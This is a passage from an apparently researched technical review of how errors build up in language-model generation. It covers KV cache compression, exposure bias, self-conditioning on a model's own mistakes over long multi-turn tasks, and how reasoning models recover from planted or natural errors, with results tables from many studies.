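with both averages weighted by attention. If A is 2%, the change is small. If a later query would have put 90% of its attention on the deleted entries, it loses almost everything it was looking for. The program has to choose what to delete before it knows which queries will come.

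A token's past attention doesn't perfectly predict how much attention it will receive later. Jana, Nishad and Singh (2026) found in *Moment-KV* that some tokens received a lot of attention over many steps, then little for a while, then a lot again. A rule based only on attention at the latest step could delete such a token while its attention is low.

Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, tested whether compressing the cache reduces accuracy more when answers are longer. They left the prompt's cache intact and kept about a twelfth of the entries for generated tokens, using SnapKV, which selects entries by recent attention. With answers limited to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 16.8 points, from 81.6% to 64.8%. With a limit of 8,192, it fell by 25.4 points, from 84.2% to 58.8%.

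They attribute the growth to repeated deletions, which is plausible but doesn't fully explain the result. Raising the limit should not affect an answer that ends before 2,048 tokens, yet the compressed model's accuracy dropped by six points. Either the model changed right answers to wrong ones later in the text, or the deletions depended on the limit. Hwang and colleagues' own method, which deletes the entries whose removal it predicts will change the next-token probabilities least, lost only 3.8 points at the higher limit.

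Deletion can also make answers longer without making them much less accurate. *ABRIDGEKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested R-KV, a deletion method designed for reasoning models, on 446 competition maths problems. With a budget of 4,096 entries, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with a full cache, a difference that chance could explain. But the model wrote 40% more, and 32% of its answers reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, compared with 3% for the full cache. With simpler deletion rules, tested on 60 of the problems, 38% to 58% of answers reached the limit and accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points.

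Cai and colleagues suggest that a model often recalculates a result when its cache no longer contains it. That would explain why R-KV's answers were longer but about as accurate. It also means that, with the compressed cache, the model used less memory for each token but took longer to finish a problem.

### Training the model to compress its own notes

Those deletion rules are applied to a model that was never trained on a cache with gaps. Cai and colleagues' AbridgeKV instead trains the model to write compressed entries and continue from them. The model writes 512 tokens, then processes a set of learned "pause tokens" that produce no text. Their keys and values replace the block's original entries, at an average of 128 per layer instead of 512. Training uses ordinary next-token prediction, so the compressed entries come to hold whatever helps the model predict later text.

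On the 446 problems, AbridgeKV scored 43.0%, compared with 43.8% for a full-cache model trained on the same data. The 95% interval for the difference is −2.3 to +0.8 points. The distribution of answer lengths did not differ significantly between the two models, and about 3% of each model's answers reached the limit. Storing a quarter of the generated cache made no measurable difference to accuracy or length, although a loss of one or two points in accuracy remains possible.

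The compressed entries lose information. Cai and colleagues inserted a random four-digit number into the model's solutions and later tested recall. The compressing model recalled the number in 73% of cases, compared with 98% for the full-cache model. But the rate was no lower after eight further compressions than after one, so the loss happened when the model compressed the block and did not grow afterwards.

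A random number is also harder to preserve than most of what a solution needs. When the model reused a number from the previous block in its own solutions, it assigned the number's later digits an average probability of 0.99. When Cai and colleagues removed or replaced the block's compressed entries, that average fell only to about 0.69, so the model could often infer the digits from the surrounding text. This may be why imperfect recall reduced accuracy so little.

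With the same compression ratio and an even split across layers, accuracy rose from 40.7% with blocks of 256 tokens to 42.5% with blocks of 1,024. With larger blocks, the text is compressed fewer times, but the model also keeps more recent tokens uncompressed, so either could explain the gain. All these results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and mostly from maths. The method also requires retraining, whereas KIVI and SnapKV work on existing models.

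### Answers of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens

LongGenBench tests long outputs by putting dozens of questions into one prompt and asking for all the answers in a single response. Jana and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B and kept the cache entries of only 512 generated tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent. Their own method, Moment-KV, and SCOPE never delete the prompt's cache entries. H2O can delete them but has the same total budget.

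| | All questions, 4K tokens | All questions, 8K tokens | Maths questions only, 8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 59.6 | 53.4 | 44.5 |
| Moment-KV | 59.9 | 49.6 | 35.6 |
| SCOPE | 58.6 | 46.2 | 27.9 |
| H2O | 51.6 | 38.9 | 25.1 |

The losses are larger at 8,000 tokens, but the compression is also greater because the same 512 entries cover twice as much text. Jana and colleagues also tuned a setting of their method separately for each test, which probably inflates its scores. Moment-KV's slight lead over the full cache at 4,000 tokens is more likely due to this tuning or chance than to a benefit from discarding context.

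LongGenBench may understate the harm to connected writing. Its questions are independent, so the model doesn't need its answer to question 12 to answer question 40. The later parts of a long program or novel depend much more on what came before.

Deleting parts of the prompt from the cache lowered accuracy more than deleting generated text. On the maths questions at 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 53.3% to 27.8% when SnapKV cut the prompt's cache to 2,048 entries, even though all the generated text stayed in the cache. Accuracy was 50.4% with Moment-KV, which kept the full prompt but only 512 generated tokens. The prompt contains the questions, so the model most likely lost some of the information it needed to answer them, which could lower accuracy even if errors didn't accumulate.

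Jana and colleagues also tested open-ended writing with HelloBench. It has no reference answers, so they had a larger Llama model write them. They scored outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. At about 8,000 tokens, the score was 0.437 both with a full cache and with Moment-KV's 512 entries. This is weak evidence that quality held up, because a story that contradicts its own first chapter could share as much wording with the reference as one that doesn't, and a better story could share less.

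### Why a short answer can hide the damage

In a common test of compressed caches, the model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. The model usually reads the text at full precision before the cache is compressed, then writes only a few words. Errors therefore have almost no chance to pass from one cache entry to the next, and the answer is too short for a changed token to affect much later text. The same search became much harder when Muller and colleagues compressed the cache block by block during reading.

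Some tests involve little or no compression. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) tested CaM, which merges cache entries after every 32 generated tokens. On questions about stories, CaM left the cache at its full size, presumably because the answers ended before the first merge. On summaries of long reports, it made the cache up to 14 times smaller.

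Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B tested several methods, including a version of SnapKV that deletes three quarters of the prompt's cached entries. HotpotQA questions have answers a few words long, while MultiNews tasks require a summary of several news articles. Both are scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference text.

| | HotpotQA | MultiNews |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 55.7 | 27.2 |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 54.4 | 27.0 |
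| SnapKV | 59.2 | 23.0 |
| CaM | 59.8 | 17.6 |

SnapKV and CaM scored higher than the full cache on HotpotQA, but on the summaries SnapKV lost 15% of the score and CaM lost 35%. KIVI, which keeps every token, lost almost nothing on the summaries. CaM's gain on HotpotQA probably has little to do with merging, since answers of a few words would end before the first merge. The gain may come from differences between the software used to run CaM and that used to run the full cache.

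The summaries don't isolate accumulation either, because a summary draws on the whole prompt, while a short answer may need only one sentence of it. Damage to the cache can also affect a short answer if the prompt is long and the search is hard enough. When Muller and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to retrieve a random ten-character code from one of 600 numbered lines, its accuracy was 90% with a full-precision cache and 74% with a cache quantized with KIVI.

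## Do a model's own mistakes cause further mistakes?

Even an unmodified model makes mistakes and then reads them back as input. Suppose a model is adding up a list and writes a running total of 40 instead of 50. If it then adds 5 and gets 45, the addition is correct and the model has only carried the old mistake forward. The old mistake causes further mistakes if the wrong total makes the model more likely to get the next addition wrong.

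The clearest evidence that a model's mistakes cause more mistakes comes from a simple addition task, and it applies to models that answer without reasoning first. For ordinary prose, researchers have found small to moderate effects and disagree about whether they grow as the text gets longer.

### Real text or the model's own

In 2015 and 2016, researchers argued that errors would build up because of exposure bias, which arises because a model trains on text written by people but then has to continue its own. They expected an odd word to create an unfamiliar context, in which the model would write another odd word. Other researchers developed training methods that avoid teacher forcing, but several comparisons found that these methods produced text that was no better, and sometimes worse.

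He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured how serious exposure bias is. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and gave it the first 20 words of an article. The next 20 to 60 words were either the real continuation or the model's own. The model then wrote 20 more words. If exposure bias were serious, the model should write better after real text, and this advantage should grow with the length of the preceding passage.

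The table shows average human ratings from 0 to 5. Quality covers grammar, information and logic, and consistency is how well the new words fit what came before.

| Length of the passage (words) | Quality after real text | Quality after model text | Consistency after real text | Consistency after model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
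| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

Continuing from real text raised quality by about 1% and consistency by about 3%, and neither advantage grew with length. The consistency ratings may overstate the effect, because staying consistent with a muddled passage is harder. Automatic scores differed by about 1% or less.

Shuffling the words of the real passage made the input much worse but lowered an automatic quality score by only 6% to 9%, and the drop shrank as the model kept writing. He, Zhang and colleagues call this self-recovery and suggest that it prevents errors from building up.

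The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this experiment. Even when the model starts from a real passage, most of the 20 new words follow words it wrote itself, so the comparison removes only part of the mismatch. They therefore also tested predictions of a single next word. Because nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, they used one trained model as a stand-in for the human writer and trained a smaller model on its output. The smaller model's predictions were at most about 3% further from the stand-in's after text the smaller model had written than after text the stand-in had written. This gap didn't grow with the length of the text either.

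They also use a two-letter example to show what serious exposure bias would require. Suppose real texts consist of two letters, each equally likely to be A or B. A model starts with A 90% of the time. After an A, it writes another A 90% of the time, so its probabilities are off by 0.4. After a B, its probabilities are correct. Half of all real texts start with A, so the model's average error on the second letter is 0.2 for real texts. For the model's own texts it is 0.36, because 90% of them start with A, the letter after which its predictions are worse.

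He, Zhang and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a model. A model that writes A too often has probably seen many texts starting with A, and should be good at continuing them. This argument is reasonable for sampling, but greedy decoding can lead a model into text it would rarely sample and hardly ever saw in training, such as the same sentence ten times in a row.

### Excess accumulated error

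Arora, El Asri and colleagues (*Why Exposure Bias Matters*, 2022) came to the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-2, a model with 117 million weights, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the ideal writer.

Their measure compares two sums of KL divergences between the ideal writer's predictions and the model's. E(l) is the sum over the first l tokens when both read reference text, and R(l) is the sum when both read the model's own text. Then

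excess accumulated error = (R(l) − E(l)) / E(l) × 100%

If the sum is 10 nats over 100 tokens of reference text and 14 nats over 100 tokens of the model's text, the excess is 40%. The excess would be zero if the model's own text caused no additional error.

Arora and colleagues found that the excess grew almost linearly with length, so the total error grew faster than the text. The excess also depended on the decoding method. The last column of the table gives the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one.

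| Decoding method | Excess accumulated error | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Sampling from the most likely tokens, up to 94% of the probability | 49% | 22% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from the 100 most likely tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

They describe the total error as growing nearly quadratically, as in the worst case in imitation-learning theory, but the error is far smaller than in that worst case. An excess of 61% makes the total 1.61 times what it would be without accumulation, compared with an upper bound of 512 times for 512 tokens.

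Researchers compute perplexity on reference text, so it doesn't measure this extra error. In the experiment, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with average error on reference text but only 0.40 with average error on the model's own text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different error rates on text they generate themselves.

Every row of the table used the same weights, so the differences must come from how the program chose tokens. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that accumulated error produces repetitive, incoherent text. Repetition could also raise the excess, because two models may disagree more in a context as unusual as a loop. Text with a low excess can still be inaccurate. At temperature 1.2, which had the lowest excess, one sample described General Grant's arrest at the invented "Battle of Camp Amish".

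### Why the two studies disagree

The decoding method explains part of the disagreement. He, Zhang and colleagues avoided greedy decoding and beam search, which had the largest excess in the later experiment. But even plain sampling had an excess of 39% in that experiment, compared with the 1% to 3% they found.

Length probably explains much of the rest. If the excess under plain sampling grew linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, the error at the 60th token would be about 9% higher than on reference text. An effect of that size is easy to miss in human ratings, though it is larger than the 3% in the single-word test.

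The studies also measured error differently. He, Zhang and colleagues used distances with an upper limit, whereas Arora and colleagues used KL divergence, which can become very large when a model gives a likely token almost no probability. Arora and colleagues also compared ordinary GPT-2 with a copy specialized in Wikipedia. As GPT-2's text drifted away from an encyclopedic style, the two models' predictions might have diverged more even if the text was no worse.

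The two findings can both be right, since the 2019 study shows that the quality of short sampled passages barely suffered, and the 2022 study shows that predictions diverged more on longer ones.

### Does the excess keep growing?

More recent measurements come from work on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, the gap in nats between the student's total error and its error on reference text widened with length. But under ordinary training and standard distillation, the excess rose quickly and then stayed at about 30% of the error on reference text however long the answer got, so the errors were not compounding.

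The students in that experiment were small models that answer questions about images. When a student was also trained to match the teacher's predictions one token after the student's own choices, the excess stayed between −10% and 10%. Training a single step away from the reference text was apparently enough to remove most of the problem.

Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, reduced the excess without training on the student's output. They trained small GPT-2 models on fixed text to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions. A smaller excess does not necessarily mean a better model, because the excess is a percentage of the error on reference text. A student with an error of 10 nats on reference text and an excess of 30% is closer to its teacher than one with an error of 20 nats and no excess.

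The teacher may also be unreliable at scoring the student's text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found that the teacher's predictions on the student's text moved further from its predictions on its own text as the sequences got longer. The teacher also consistently gave the student's chosen tokens less probability than the student did. Some of the measured excess may therefore come from the teacher scoring text unlike its own rather than from the student's mistakes.

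Tasks with a checkable answer avoid this problem. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model that predicts how a program's data changes as the program runs. The model had to track the order of five items through a series of swaps. When it wrote both the swaps and the resulting orders, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When it received the correct swaps and only had to work out the orders, it was still 90% accurate at 128 steps.

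Most failures in this experiment began when the model wrote down a wrong swap. Every later order was then bound to be wrong, even if the model applied all the remaining swaps perfectly. The experiment therefore shows mistakes being carried forward, which can look like compounding, but it doesn't show whether they caused new ones.

The effect can also depend on the instructions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models play a controller for 36 turns, with either their own earlier messages or the real controller's in the conversation. With light instructions, the choice of messages made no difference. With very detailed instructions, models given their own messages drifted away from the reference within ten turns and did not return to it, while models given the real controller's messages stayed level. Averaged over all the instructions, the main score, which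 measures shared wording, did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

### A running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether a model's own mistakes cause further mistakes, using a task with a single right answer at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user names one word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total and reply with only the new total.

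For example, if "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after these two words is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) follow, the total becomes −39. The dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge and the user provides the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

The researchers recorded two kinds of accuracy:

- Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.
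- Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to that point.

Turn accuracy doesn't count an old mistake carried forward as a new one, so if turn accuracy falls after a mistake, the model has become worse at the individual steps.

All the models except the two smallest, which have 4 billion weights each, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall that far. Turn accuracy also fell steadily as the conversation went on. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones.

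Self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes after earlier ones, can't explain the low task accuracy, because it only begins after a first mistake. The later turns must have been less reliable than the first. The first turn is also easier than the others, because adding a number to zero only requires looking up that number.

In separate tests, the model made almost no errors when looking up numbers or when adding pairs of numbers, even over many turns. Accuracy fell slowly when the model kept a running total of numbers that the user supplied directly, and faster when it also had to look them up. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) later found that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could reliably keep a written counter that went up by one each time. So a long series of dependent steps isn't enough to cause failure if each step is easy.

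### Rewriting the model's past answers

Falling turn accuracy has at least two possible causes. The model may get worse because the conversation is longer, or because the conversation contains the model's own earlier mistakes. In an ordinary run, the length and the number of mistakes increase together.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of conversation length by replacing the model's earlier answers with answers in the same format, a chosen share of which were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. The conversation length stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

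Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was completely correct, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This is strong evidence that errors in the context cause new errors, because the researchers changed only the errors.

Models with more than 200 billion weights, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained only correct answers. But their accuracy, like that of smaller models, fell as the share of wrong answers in the history increased.

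Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model follow a few correct examples in its prompt. If the examples are its own wrong answers, the most likely continuation is another wrong answer. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, so there is no reason to expect size alone to help.

The inserted errors may differ from those a model would make itself. A history full of arbitrary totals could also make it unclear whether the task is still to add. But a model that makes many errors in ordinary use ends up with a similar history.

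Accuracy also improved when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context, and keeping fewer turns improved it more. This works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new number. In a task that depends on information from much earlier, the same method would delete what the model needs.

### Why thinking models were immune

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations:

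- Reinforcement learning rewards these models for right answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains.
- The program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each new turn more independently.

The models also didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning, and a mistake can't mislead a model that doesn't use it. In this task, a model can ignore its old totals because all the words to add up are still in the conversation. Thinking may protect a model less when its own output is the only record of what it has done.

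Gemma3 models without this special training still self-conditioned when they used a chain of thought. But their earlier reasoning also stayed in the context, because they stopped reasoning if it was removed. The comparison therefore changed both the training and the history, so it can't show which of the two explanations is right. A better test would leave old reasoning that contains errors in the context of a model trained by reinforcement learning.

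Asking Gemma3 models to check their previous total before each turn helped at first, but the checks filled the context sooner and performance then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited from checking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

### How many steps in one answer?

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even large models failed beyond about six words. With reasoning, the results in 2025 were:

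| Model | Words in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If every addition had the same independent risk of error, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one fatal error in 9,800 steps. All of these models now have successors, but there seem to be no newer results on this test.

Newer results on other tasks are mixed. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had models compute a standard checksum through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the one before, and presents the result as evidence against the pessimistic view of compounding. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the models got the round number wrong, which they never wrote down. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that models can count only a short way without writing anything, and that this limit has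 barely changed between model generations.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) split long computer tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Their success rates over six segments were 47% and 16%. These figures can't show whether earlier trouble made later segments harder, because the 88% and 74% are geometric means, so raising them to the sixth power gives the final success rates by definition.

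The adding task also has limits, most of which are noted in the paper. Real tasks allow many actions and often more than one good plan, so success at adding is necessary for long work but not sufficient. Task accuracy counts a run as failed even if the model later corrects itself. Further training might also remove the effect. And a model can in principle add a long list in parallel, so the single-turn test may not require long chains of steps. For that reason, the test was repeated with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel, and the results were similar. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning.

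### Mistakes in reasoning, conversation and action

Some kinds of earlier mistakes can still mislead models that think. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts at a problem in the context of 11 models. Performance on eight reasoning tasks dropped by 10% to 20%, and the new solutions contained errors similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. The effect remained even when models had recognized that the earlier attempt was wrong. A failed attempt at the same problem is probably much harder to ignore than an old total, because it offers a ready-made solution.

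A model's earlier mistakes can hurt its performance even on problems it usually solves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models 50 times on each problem, with and without their own wrong answers earlier in the conversation. The rank correlation between success rates without wrong answers and success rates after two was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. An even drop across all problems would have kept their ranking the same, so the errors changed which problems each model solved most reliably. The correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell.

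Observations of ordinary conversations are harder to interpret. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), 18 models answered questions about videos as clues arrived one by one. Models dropped a wrong answer at the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after four or more wrong turns in a row.

Difficulty alone could produce such a decline. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and models drop a wrong answer 90% of the time on the easy ones and 30% of the time on the hard ones. The average is 60% after one wrong answer. Most of the easy questions then leave the group, so the average after two wrong answers is 37.5%, even though the rate for each type of question hasn't changed. The researchers recognize this problem and also edited the histories directly to separate the effect of difficulty from that of earlier mistakes.

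*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models in 100-turn conversations. When the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full conversation in the context and 82–86% with a verified summary instead. But the summary was shorter as well as free of errors, so this comparison doesn't isolate self-conditioning the way the rewritten histories did.

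Errors can become more or less frequent in later turns, depending on the task. In *HalluHard* (2026), on tasks that required citations, models invented more facts as conversations went on, often by repeating the same false references. On programming tasks, they invented facts less often in later turns.

Agents, which act through software tools, can also get stuck on their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent tests and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures, respectively, resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step in a run was wrong.

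*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often repeated a tool call that had just failed. When the error message quoted the failed call, so that it appeared twice in the context, the models were roughly twice as likely to repeat it. Making the message more or less informative had no clear effect. This fits the idea that the models were continuing a pattern in the text, regardless of the error message's content.

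A program can safely remove mistakes from the history of a running sum, where a wrong answer changes only the text. But an agent that has deleted the wrong file or booked the wrong flight needs to know that it did so. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) finds that removing the record of a mistake can do harm when its consequences remain, and points out that in the experiments establishing self-conditioning, mistakes could not affect anything outside the text.

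## Can a model recover once it has gone wrong, and can it be trained to?

Reasoning models usually recover from a single mistake that a researcher plants in their chain of thought. Models recover much less often from their own mistakes, partly because they rarely notice them. Training a model on its own text can help, and some of the clearest gains are in heavily quantized models.

### One wrong step in a right solution

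*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tests how nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights cope with a disturbance in their reasoning. The researchers collected correct solutions from the models, cut each one at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and had the same model continue eight times. The maths test used 600 problems that every model had solved.

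The table shows how much the changes lengthened or shortened the reasoning in three of the models.

| Change | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +14% | 0% | +8% |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −37% | −60% | −44% |
| Random characters | +111% | +34% | +6% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +124% | +167% |
| Wrong step | +32% | +9% | +16% |
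| False mathematical fact | +66% | +15% | +18% |
| Start of unrelated reasoning | +146% | +21% | +35% |

A model passed a problem if at least five of its eight continuations were right. Most models passed nearly all the problems after every kind of change, although early changes tended to do more harm. The smallest model was the least robust, passing 73% of the problems when a Wikipedia paragraph appeared a tenth of the way through.

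A wrong step therefore made most models write more text but seldom made them get the answer wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is unusual because its reasoning grew by 390% after a wrong step and by 404% after a correct one, so most of that growth can't come from fixing an error.

Von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps in logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 94.2% after one wrong step to 84.9% after five, and the 1.5B model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. QwQ-32B stayed above 99%. If each wrong step had independently caused the 7B model to get 5.8% of its answers wrong, its accuracy after five would have been only 74%.

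These rates probably overstate how well the models recover. The test excluded every problem that at least one model had failed, so it provides little evidence about recovery on hard problems. Some of the planted errors may also have been correct steps. In the paper's example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the number. The supposedly wrong step is that the new number equals 500 plus the original, which is correct.

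### Corrected, bypassed or passed on

A right answer after a planted error doesn't prove that the model fixed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. Suppose a problem involves 3 boxes of 4 pens, and the researchers change a line of the solution to "7 × 4 = 28".

- Self-correction: the model points out that there are 3 boxes, not 7, and continues with 12.
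- Error propagation: the model continues with 28 and gets the wrong answer.
- Silent bypass: the model continues with 12 without mentioning the wrong line.

Jia and Mu took correct solutions from three models, altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

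| | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On GSM8K, Gemma reached the right answer by silent bypass in 94.5% of cases and by explicit correction in only 1.6%. It could apparently solve these easy problems without relying on the damaged line. On harder tasks it relied more on what it had written, so it passed on more errors. DeepSeek's model, the only one of the three trained specifically for reasoning, passed on far fewer.

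The split between bypass and correction is unreliable because another language model sorted the recoveries. When Jia and Mu reworded its instructions, the share of Gemma's recoveries that counted as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89%. The propagation rates don't depend on the wording, but the one for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a random sample, two human readers found that 24% of Gemma's continuations passed on the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Even 24% is higher than the rates on the other two tests.

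The size of a numerical error mattered little. Adding 1 to a number did almost as much harm as doubling it and adding 3, with a difference of at most four points. The same kinds of change led to wrong answers in 3.9% of Gemma's GSM8K solutions and 64.5% of its solutions to a harder set of arithmetic problems.

Across all tests of Gemma, 33.5% of early errors led to wrong answers, compared with 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of late ones. When more text remains, a model has more chances to correct a mistake, but more steps also depend on it. The added dependence seems to have had the stronger effect here, since 41.0% of errors propagated when at least nine steps remained and only 19.7% when one or two did.

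Sometimes a model recovers after its reasoning has ended. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the reasoning. In one case, the reasoning ended with an answer of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. Three DeepSeek-R1 models recovered this way on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error much more often, on 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of MATH-500 problems.

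### Mistakes of the model's own

Planted errors are often easier for a model to detect than natural ones. A model is most likely to make a mistake where the problem is hard for it or where it has learned something false, and the same weakness can keep it from detecting the mistake. A planted error, by contrast, usually interrupts a solution that was going well.

Phan and colleagues also looked at ordinary answers with nothing planted in them. In at most 1.9% of all problems, the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. They call this the recovery rate, but the denominator includes problems where there was nothing to recover from. Among answers whose reasoning had gone wrong, the rate was between 0% and 11%. This figure still excludes mistakes that the model fixed before its reasoning ended.

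Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, measured recovery from the models' own mistakes more directly. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, none specially trained to reason, solved maths problems step by step. Another language model located the first wrong step in each failed solution. Theron then kept the text up to and including that step and had the original model continue. Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer 21.4% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 13.4%, Mistral-7B 6.6% and Phi-4 3.0%. Each model had solved these same problems in some attempts, so it usually had the necessary ability.

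The contrast with the planted errors is partly due to the different models and problems. Even so, a 95% recovery rate on planted errors is not a reliable estimate of how often a model recovers from its own mistakes.

### When is an answer lost?

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, looked for the point at which a failing answer becomes hard to save. They took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at AIME 2026 problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced positions, and had the model write 16 continuations from every cut. In the examples they show, many continuations from the early cuts succeeded, but after some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

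The drop suggests that one wrong turn can do more damage than a gradual build-up of small errors. The model might still recover occasionally, because 16 failures are compatible with a true success rate of several percent. The total length limit also stayed the same, so a late cut left the model less room to start again.

Computer agents show a similar pattern. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) took 47 failed runs of software-repair agents and restarted them from different points. The most damaging step came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later, so the agent often had a short period in which it could still have saved the task. In some runs, the chance of success instead fell gradually after the largest drop.

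Some reasoning failures also come from chance in sampling, when the model could have reached the correct answer from the same point. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) resampled from the last valid step before a failure. At least one continuation was correct for some problems, while every continuation failed for others.

### Doubt from outside

Theron asked the models to state their confidence in each step after completing it. At the first wrong step, average confidence was still between 95.3% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at fewer than 2% of the other three models' errors. Stated confidence was therefore almost useless for finding mistakes.

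The models did respond to doubt that they hadn't generated themselves. Theron either replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 95% or 10%, or left it unchanged and added a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error. The last two columns show the results when the same confidence figures followed a correct step.

| Right answers (%) | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, told of error | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% |
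|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

Detecting the error was clearly one obstacle, but there were others, since the models failed more than half the time even when told which step was wrong. Phi-4's results are uncertain because they come from only 25 problems.

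Doubt in the wrong place does harm, so a program that inserts it has to be accurate enough. Let π be the share of its warnings that fall on real errors, G the gain in accuracy at a wrong step and L the loss at a correct one. The warnings raise accuracy on average if πG is greater than (1 − π)L, which means

π > L / (G + L)

For Llama, G is 10.2 points and L is 13.0, so at least 56% of the warnings must be right, compared with 36% for Qwen.

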